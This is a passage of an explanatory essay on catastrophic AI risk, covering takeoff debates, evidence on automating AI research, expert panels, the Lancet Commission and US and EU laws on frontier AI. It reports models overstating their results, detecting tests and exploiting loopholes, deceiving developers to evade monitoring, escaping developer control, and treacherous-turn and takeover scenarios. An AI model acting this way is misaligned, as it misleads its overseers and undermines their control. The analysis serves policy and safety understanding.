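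Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested research ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen, and spent thousands of dollars on their experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their scores provide little evidence of whether they could invent one.

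This was only one problem, but it tested research taste, which the AI Futures Project's takeoff model depends on. The project's August update cites preliminary results more favourable to AI, from tests by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research taste in tasks whose answers a computer can check. Together, the results suggest that AI has become good at choosing between experiments when success is easy to score, but remains much weaker at coming up with a new method.

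Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, partly supported both sides in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This suggests a loop that improves only software could raise capability a lot. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If better algorithms come from many experiments, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon have to wait for results, and *r* would have to exceed the higher threshold.

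The think tank IFP concludes, rightly it seems, that there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but much less evidence of how far that would accelerate AI's capabilities. The 2026 results count against the claim that an explosion is already under way. They provide less evidence about what would happen after full automation, because an *r* above 1 has its full effect only once people are no longer the slowest part of the loop.

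### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who doubted that extinction estimates could guide policy, set out the main rival view in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a laboratory breakthrough takes time to affect society.

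Their examples come from fields where mistakes are dangerous. A company sold American hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the tool, it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the illness it detected had already been noticed. Hospitals discover such flaws only by using a product carefully for years, and they would still need to do so if AI progressed faster.

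Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence translates easily into power. People already get much of their power from tools and institutions, and they will have AI tools as well. The two expect human work to shift towards supervising AI through audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which do not require the supervisor to be smarter than the system. They think a badly designed AI would not get control of anything important, because it would first have to prove reliable in less important jobs.

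*AI 2027* has a good reply to the argument about adoption, because its takeoff happens inside one company, which can use its own AI for research without waiting for hospitals or other institutions to adopt it. Diffusion limits how soon a superintelligence would change the economy, but hardly affects how soon a company could build one. Bostrom's treacherous turn answers the point about reliability, because a system that understood it was being tested would have a strong reason to behave well. Neither reply shows that the research loop is fast. If AI research needs slow experiments, Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply inside the company too.

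In 2025 they also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, because the events themselves were too unpredictable. By July 2026 an AI model had matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. This doesn't refute the prediction, but AI closed the gap quickly enough to put it in doubt.

In November 2025, members of the two camps wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built AI that could do nearly everything people do, that such AI would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that nobody had yet solved alignment. They disagreed mostly about whether AI that capable is close.

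By November 2026 the sceptics had moved further. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Narayanan and the researcher Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They still expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects, and they don't assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence. Their main evidence is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits Epoch AI's experiment well.

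That gap is a better argument against a fast takeoff than the original one about diffusion, because it concerns the research itself. But much of AI research can be scored automatically, for example by measuring whether a new training method produces a better model with the same computing power. An AI that was poor at open-ended work could still make steady gains by trying thousands of variations, as long as it had the chips to test them.

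The three authors want governments to reform institutions and invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. The AI Futures Project would rather slow the leading companies. Resilience would help in a slow or fairly quick takeoff, and it does not depend on anyone's estimate of *r*. It would do much less in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the system attacks only after making sure people can't recover.

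## International panels and the Lancet Commission

Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI Futures Project all address their advice to governments, which had hardly discussed AI catastrophe before 2023. Since then, governments have signed a joint declaration on the subject and set up panels of scientists to review the evidence. In October 2026, a medical commission named malicious use of AI and nuclear war as the only two threats that could wipe out humanity this century. Most of these bodies take AI catastrophe seriously but take no position on whether takeoff would be fast or slow.

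### One sentence, then a declaration

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

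The sentence gives no mechanism, probability or date. Someone who expected Bostrom's fast takeoff could sign it, and so could someone worried only about bioweapons. The signatures are therefore good evidence that prominent researchers were concerned, but not that they agreed on an argument.

That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, either through deliberate misuse or through failure to keep the models in line with human intent. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and does not mention extinction. The governments called the rate of change in AI rapid and uncertain, and made no forecast.

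Governments then became less interested in catastrophic risk. France called the 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and Vice President Vance told the audience in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. India called the 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many researchers who study AI's present harms disliked the shift in attention towards extinction risk. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic media. In June, the journal *Nature* used an editorial to tell people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

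Part of this charge is a claim about psychology, which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They studied 10,800 people across three online experiments in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how worried they were about various dangers.

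The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. The samples were large enough that a substantial drop in concern about immediate harms would probably have shown up.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that ordinary people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a survey respondent can worry about both at once, while parliaments have limited time and funders have limited budgets. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage. To test whether concern about extinction draws institutions away from bias, researchers would need to compare what legislators debated and what funders paid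 for before and after 2023.

### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

The nations at Bletchley also commissioned a regular review of the science. For the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drew on the work of more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. They sort the risks into three classes:

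| Class | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Crime using AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs; effects on human autonomy |

The classes group risks by cause rather than severity, so loss of control is listed with chatbots making up facts. Effects on autonomy include the weakening of people's judgement when they rely on AI, which resembles gradual disempowerment on a small scale.

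The 2026 edition dropped the 2025 edition's sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability. Critics of extinction talk could fairly cite this as the kind of institutional crowding-out that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't detect. But other bodies already cover bias and privacy, and most of the risks still on the list are harming people now.

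Bengio and colleagues count a situation as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts think this could end with humanity marginalised or extinct, while others find it implausible. They judge that AI systems in early 2026 lacked the abilities needed to cause loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

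They also found that models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. This makes the judgement about current systems less reassuring, because that judgement relies partly on test results. The finding also removes one reason for thinking Bostrom's treacherous turn far-fetched, although the behaviour falls well short of one, since a model can recognise a test without planning to deceive people.

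In the report, Bengio and colleagues consider several paths for AI progress plausible between now and 2030. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps for lack of data or energy. It could also continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. They do not say how likely each path is.

This lets experts who disagree about takeoff sign the same document, and it accurately reflects the state of the evidence. But it makes the report less useful to decision-makers, because a minister could cite it to justify either doing nothing, by planning for the plateau, or taking emergency powers, by planning for the acceleration. Under RAND's approach to deep uncertainty, governments would test each policy against all of these futures, but the report leaves that work to them.

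Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives, so governments that act early may commit to measures that don't work, and those that wait may be unprepared when the harm comes. A faster takeoff makes the dilemma worse. If a good study takes two years and capabilities change little in that time, waiting for it does little harm. But if a takeoff lasts 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's example, the study comes out after the takeoff is over.

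### The UN panel and the doubling of tasks

The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel in 2025 and approved the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *AI explained* describes their role as scientific rather than regulatory, so the panel can do no more than inform a treaty.

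The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. It plans a full report for 2027. In its announcement, the United Nations (2026) stressed the panel's warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. eWeek took its headline, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*, from a starker passage. The panel also warned that people could lose control of AI systems as these become more autonomous and deceptive, according to Business Standard (2026).

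Its most quoted finding is that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. As eWeek makes clear, the figure refers to the length of tasks, the same kind of quantity as METR's time horizon. Length and complexity often go together, but copying out a thousand addresses is slow and simple, and an expert may need only a minute to spot the flaw in a proof.

Suppose AI can reliably do tasks that take a person one working day. A year of full-time work is about 250 times as long, or eight doublings. AI would reach year-long tasks in 32 months if the length of task it can do doubles every four months, and in 56 months if it doubles every seven. The slower rate would give governments two more years to prepare.

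The range may reflect uncertainty about one steady rate, which would mean smooth exponential growth and no sign of an intelligence explosion. It may instead mean that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four, in which case progress is speeding up, as in the models behind *AI 2027*. METR's early data gave some support to the second reading, with a doubling time of about seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole but about four in the last part of that period. A single change of pace is weak evidence of a feedback loop, though, because companies were also spending more on computing power and using new training methods.

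The panel expects self-improving AI to become more deeply embedded in the economy and to converge with biotechnology and quantum computing. It is unsure whether the productivity gains will lead to broader economic growth. These views are consistent with either a slow or a fast takeoff.

### What risk professionals worry about

The World Economic Forum publishes a yearly survey of how severe people expect various global risks to be. For the *Global Risks Report 2026*, it questioned more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and civil society in August and September 2025. They rated 33 risks over the next two years and the next ten.

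| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |

AI climbed further between the short-term and long-term lists than any other risk. Its short-term rank is low partly because the Forum lists misinformation and cyberattacks separately. AI contributes to both, and respondents ranked them near the top in the short and long term. But the climb suggests that risk professionals expect AI itself to become much more dangerous within the decade.

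The survey can't show how dangerous AI is. It only ranks risks, so the fifth-worst risk could be nearly as severe as the worst or far milder. The Forum's definition of adverse outcomes covers harm to individuals, businesses, ecosystems and economies, which would include mass unemployment as well as the catastrophes Yudkowsky described. Most respondents are not AI specialists. The ranking is best read as a measure of how far concern has spread among people who plan for risk in their jobs.

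Some assessments still give AI a narrower role. The *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026* covers five threats, and the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) lists AI's use in military decision-making alongside climate change, biodiversity loss and weapons of mass destruction. This is close to RAND's view of AI as an amplifier.

### How the Lancet Commission counted

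Medicine came to the subject late. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, a peer-reviewed paper calling for collaboration, observes that existential and global catastrophic risks remain largely outside mainstream public health. The largest attempt so far to bring them into it is the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which the medical journal announced in December 2022. Its chairs are Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund. They presented the results in Berlin on 11 October 2026.

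The Commission defines threats broadly. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes them as the largest causes of future health loss that policy can change, whether diseases, habits or social conditions. The Commission measures health loss in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), each equal to a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. COVID-19 caused about 500 million DALYs.

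For most threats, the Commission estimated an "amenable burden" between 2025 and 2100. Murray explained on an IHME podcast that the researchers looked at how each threat had developed in every country over about 35 years, found the best and worst records, and asked what would happen if the whole world followed one or the other. The difference between those two futures is the burden that policy could affect. No country has reversed the rise in obesity, for example, but some have kept it much smaller than others.

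Murray preferred a range to a single forecast because a forecast can lead to policy changes that make it wrong. He also wanted to exclude merely imagined utopias and horror stories.

*Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists the fifteen threats that each had an amenable burden of more than a billion DALYs: air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, the collapse of international health aid, conventional war, alcohol, high blood pressure, income inequality, low educational attainment, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. Obesity had the largest burden, at 23.1 billion. Low educational attainment had 16.1 billion, more than two thirds of it in sub-Saharan Africa. The burdens overlap, so they can't be added together.

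The Commission calls all of these threats catastrophic, using the word much more loosely than most of the risk literature does. Its baseline forecast is that humanity will lose 246 billion DALYs from all causes by 2100, so a threat can qualify with a burden equal to about 0.4% of that, spread over 75 years. Smoking easily meets this standard, although it will never kill a tenth of humanity in five years.

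### Why only two threats have extinction potential

The remaining two threats are malicious use of AI and a nuclear war large enough to cause worldwide famine. The Commission put them at the top of its pyramid because it thought they could cause human extinction by 2100, though with low probability. Malicious use here mainly means people using AI to create biological weapons.

The Commission also excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes, which could in theory kill everyone but are very unlikely to do so this century. Mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, might get past the immune systems of people and other living things. The Commission left it out because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

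Natural pandemics are on the list but not at the top. In Stanford Medicine's *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease* (2026), Murray gives the usual evolutionary argument that a natural disease that kills too many of its hosts tends to stop spreading. Someone who wants to do harm does not care whether the pathogen survives in the long run.

The Commission did not apply its normal method to the two top threats. No country has had an AI catastrophe, so there are no best and worst records to compare. The Commission did some modelling of nuclear near misses, but for AI it relied on published opinions from specialists, the public and superforecasters. This was reasonable, because a method that draws its worst case from the past can't detect an unprecedented threat. But AI's position on the list therefore rests on a different and weaker kind of evidence than obesity's. The treatment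 of mirror life also looks inconsistent, because the Commission excluded it for lack of data yet included AI despite the same problem.

The Commission also borrowed its probabilities, which *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces to the 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters there put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Those forecasts predate ChatGPT. They also cover extinction from AI in general, including scenarios in which AI seizes power by itself, and the tournament asked about engineered pathogens separately. The Commission has no estimate for the specific threat it names, and the probability for malicious use alone could be much lower than the figures for AI as a whole.

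A rough calculation still shows why AI belongs on the list. If 8 billion people each lost 40 years of healthy life, extinction would cause a loss of 320 billion DALYs, not counting people who would have been born later. A 0.4% chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 1.3 billion DALYs, just above the Commission's threshold. A 3% chance gives 9.6 billion, less than half the burden of obesity. AI therefore qualifies even at the sceptics' 0.4%, provided that policy could remove most of the risk, but it would not come first at either probability if the Commission ranked threats by expected burden.

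The Commission's list has no separate entry for biological weapons that people make without AI. This omission probably overstates AI's share of the danger, since governments ran large biological weapons programmes decades before language models existed.

### From a joke to the top of the list

Murray says policymakers laughed when the Commission raised the malicious use of AI about three years before the launch, and that concern about it was then a fringe view. He read Ord and others who think about the very distant future, but tried not to get caught up in what he called "overly Star Wars type stuff". The bioweapons argument persuaded him most, and he found that people close to the leading AI companies were also very worried about it.

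Euan Ashley, the Stanford doctor who interviewed Murray, had a similar change of mind. He was still a little sceptical when he saw AI on Murray's list about a year earlier, but said recent progress had convinced him. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more guarded and calls malicious use of AI a "wildcard".

These reactions show that the idea has become acceptable in medicine, but they add little evidence about the size of the risk. Doctors know much about how diseases spread and how hospitals fail under pressure, but they have no special insight into how capable AI will become. Ashley was responding to the same news as everyone else.

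Murray told Ashley that it probably doesn't matter whether the extinction risk is 1%, 5% or 10%, because any of these would justify taking it seriously. That is true for precautions that require little sacrifice, but the difference matters when deciding whether to make a sacrifice as large as delaying superintelligence for a decade.

### Does the ranking need a takeoff?

An AI-assisted pandemic does not require human-level general AI, let alone a takeoff. Models already have at least one of the abilities that the biosecurity experts thought would make a large epidemic more likely. The Commission could therefore rank AI beside nuclear war without taking a view on recursive self-improvement.

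Extinction is harder to explain in this way. RAND's extinction study found that even an extremely lethal disease would leave survivors, and a terrorist who releases a pathogen can't keep hunting them. Killing everyone would require a pathogen far worse than any known one, several pathogens at once, or something that kept working towards extinction after society had collapsed. The last possibility is close to the AI takeover scenario and requires a system far more capable and independent than one that answers a terrorist's questions.

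This objection does not refute the Commission's claim of extinction potential, which is only that the probability is above zero. RAND's team did not rule out extinction from AI either, though it was more sceptical than the Commission about nuclear war. Still, a reader who is certain that no takeoff will happen should put the chance of extinction from malicious use well below the tournament's figures, but should remain almost as worried about a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions.

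Speed matters for misuse in a different way, even without superintelligence, because it affects whether defences are ready before attackers gain a dangerous ability. Suppose governments need three years to make the screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory everywhere. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closely guarded model and takes four years to reach models that anyone can download, the screening will be ready in time. If it takes one year, attackers will have the ability for two years before screening is compulsory everywhere.

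Murray mentions regulating more closely who can buy the ingredients for making pathogens, and making hospitals more resilient to attacks on their systems. Both would help however fast AI advances. He also names loss of control as a danger, and considers alignment the hardest problem because the companies say competition with China prevents them from slowing down. The Commission mainly recommends health systems that are ready for threats, more investment in innovation, and a permanent body to monitor all 17 threats. A health ministry could carry out much of that programme and be better prepared for an AI-assisted pandemic, but this would do very little about an AI system that nobody could switch off.

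## Laws that define catastrophic AI risk

Scientific panels and medical commissions can only advise, but legislators can make companies liable for fines. To do that, they have to define catastrophe precisely enough for a court to apply the definition. Three American states define it as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, while the forecasting panels usually asked about 800 million deaths. Legislators took no position on takeoff in these laws, but the deadlines and thresholds they set work only if AI progress stays below a certain speed.

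### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines a "critical harm" as any of these, if a covered model causes it or "materially" enables it:

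- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with "limited human oversight" and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The bill did not define "mass casualties" or list loss of control as a separate harm. But it counted some early signs of loss of control as safety incidents if they made a critical harm more likely. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request and the escape of its weights, the numbers that determine how a model works.

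Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and required them to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. Those limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model the bill covered.

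According to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. OpenAI added that weapons and national security were matters for the federal government. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that nobody would build on an open model if its developer might have to switch it off. Her objection applied less to the final text, which required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that some of the dispute came from misreadings of the bill, which people called everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian".

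Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, objected that the bill addressed hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable ones such as deepfakes and discrimination. Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of the demonstrable risks. Lofgren also thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support legal requirements. That objection is harder to answer, because the value of a duty to test for catastrophic abilities depends on the quality of the tests. Yoshua Bengio thought the bill was right to let developers choose the tests, and called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Anthropic gave the bill measured support after suggesting amendments, some of which the legislature adopted. The company expected AI to have the potential for serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. Other supporters of regulation thought the amendments had gone too far, for instance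 by replacing a standard of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He wanted rules to be based on evidence about AI's abilities and to keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this by requiring a state agency to revise the computing threshold every year from 2027.

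### One definition in three states

Exactly a year after the veto, California enacted SB 53. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

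- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

Earlier drafts set a higher threshold. A July 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis gives it as more than 100 people. New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm" and required at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's lawmakers then replaced much of their text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and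 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same definition and became law that July.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
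| Property damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | – | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Takes effect | – | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

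All three laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which they define as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

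These duties are much weaker than SB 1047's, because none of the three laws forbids a company from releasing a dangerous model. The company chooses its own danger thresholds, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own rules. A company that promises little is therefore less exposed to penalties than one that promises a lot and falls short. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company complies with the law and its own framework, but not whether the framework is strict enough. New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with the full set of duties.

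The laws also require less incident reporting than SB 1047 would have. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft increased the risk of a critical harm. Under these laws, OpenBrain in *AI 2027* would not have to report the theft of its model until somebody was hurt. Even if nobody is harmed, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. Without that exemption, companies would have a reason to stop running such tests.

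### Fifty people and 800 million

A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity would kill about 16 million times as many people as the states' threshold of 50 deaths. For 2050, the LEAP panel forecast a 62% chance of an AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, but only a 2% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity. A legislator and a forecaster who both say "catastrophic AI risk" may therefore be discussing events that differ about thirtyfold in likelihood. The comparison is approximate because the states' definition is not the same as the panel's definition of the smaller event. It is broader in that its damage threshold is a hundredth as high, but narrower in that it covers only frontier models and three kinds of conduct.

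A low threshold makes sense in a law because it determines when a company has to prepare, and a company that prepares for a bioweapon that kills 50 people has at least begun to prepare for one that kills 50 million. Legislators who doubt that AI could ever take over can still vote for a law with a low threshold. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act didn't need to specify a number of deaths because it only commissioned a report, but a state has to specify one if it is going to fine companies.

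The drawback is that all harms above the threshold count equally. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of causing 60 deaths, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing 800 million. The expected number of deaths is 6 for the first and 800,000 for the second. Both could qualify as a catastrophic risk, and the definition doesn't require a company to spend more on the second. A company could even argue that a 0.1% chance is not "material", since the laws don't define the word.

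Some routes to catastrophe in earlier analyses fall outside the definition. Gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks are excluded because they involve no single incident. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so they would not cover RAND's scenario in which an AI system advising American commanders wrongly reports a nuclear attack. A financial crash would be hard to count in New York because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the final RAISE Act, excludes losses in the value of shares.

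The list includes loss of control, but only if it leads to enough injuries or property damage. An AI system that escaped its developer and quietly gathered resources would not yet have caused a catastrophe in the legal sense, though the risk that it might cause one later could count. Bostrom and Carlsmith would consider the escape itself the main danger, because it might be too late to respond by the time anyone was hurt.

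### Systemic risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no threshold for deaths. Under Article 3(65), the term includes harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". A flaw in one widely used model, for example, can spread to every product that other companies build on it. This concept is closer to the one used in financial regulation than to those in the literature on extinction.

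Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators can judge using benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

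Companies can sign a code of practice that describes how to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and reassess it until it is acceptable. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework from METR that draws on the code, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Unlike the American definition, this description does not require anyone to be hurt.

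Europe's approach covers more routes to catastrophe than the American laws do. It includes harmful manipulation and damage to fundamental rights, which are part of the slow erosion that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though the rules still examine one model at a time. It also goes further in requiring companies to keep reducing a risk. However, the code's first safety commitment is to keep systemic risks "acceptable", so somebody has to decide how much risk that is. A regulator and a company could both accept that wording and still disagree a hundredfold about how much risk it allows.

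### Rules for a takeoff of months

A rule is of little use if the takeoff ends before anyone has to comply with it. The table shows how many times each legal interval fits into takeoffs of three lengths: 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's policy example; nine months, the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence in *AI 2027*; and one week, which is fast by Bostrom's definition.

| Legal interval | 18 months | 9 months | 1 week |
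|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (incident reports in New York and Illinois) | 182 | 91 | 2 |
| 15 days (incident reports in California) | 36 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 months (summaries of internal risks) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 year (audits and framework reviews) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Incident reports are fast enough for any scenario except Bostrom's fast takeoff. Europe has similar deadlines. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But these periods begin only when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. If a system is good at hiding what it does, discovery could take months, and a shorter deadline would not help.

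The quarterly summaries matter most for the kind of takeoff in *AI 2027*, which happens inside a company before the public sees the models. In Gan's model, a summary filed three months before the takeoff ends would describe systems that had made only half their gains in capability, with most of the hazard still to come. A yearly audit could miss such a takeoff completely. The one in *AI 2027* runs from March to December, so audits held every January would fall before and after it.

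A different problem with computing thresholds is that they can miss advanced models. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The state laws count later rounds of training as well as the first. If Anthropic's figures do too, those models are not legally frontier models, and the laws do not require a risk report when they are released. This supports Newsom's point that size is a poor guide to danger. But the law that replaced SB 1047 after he vetoed it still uses 10^26, and it does not allow the figure to be changed by regulation, as SB 1047 would have. A state department only recommends changes each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature has to pass them.

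A software explosion would make the problem much worse. In the earlier example, where software efficiency first doubles in six months and *r* is 1.2, the computing power needed for a given level of ability would fall tenfold in about a year and a half and a thousandfold in about three years. A model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start could then be matched with 10^23, far below both the American and the European thresholds. Europe is better prepared for this because the Commission must update its threshold when algorithms improve, and can classify a model by its abilities in the meantime. It is unclear whether officials could act fast enough.

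The laws therefore suit a slow takeoff, though some of their duties would still be useful in a takeoff lasting only a year or two. They are meant to produce information, which someone would still have to act on. New York's office can pass incident reports to other agencies, but the Act gives it no power to stop a training run.

### What experts expected to work

In early 2025, before any of the three state laws passed, RAND asked 24 American experts on AI technology and policy to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. Romanosky and colleagues report that the experts were not very optimistic about any of them, and grew more sceptical over the rounds about whether most were feasible. The experts thought incentives for finding and disclosing risks, and voluntary safety standards, were the most promising. They placed mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government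 restrictions on who may develop or use AI among the least promising. They saw little chance of comprehensive federal action within five to ten years.

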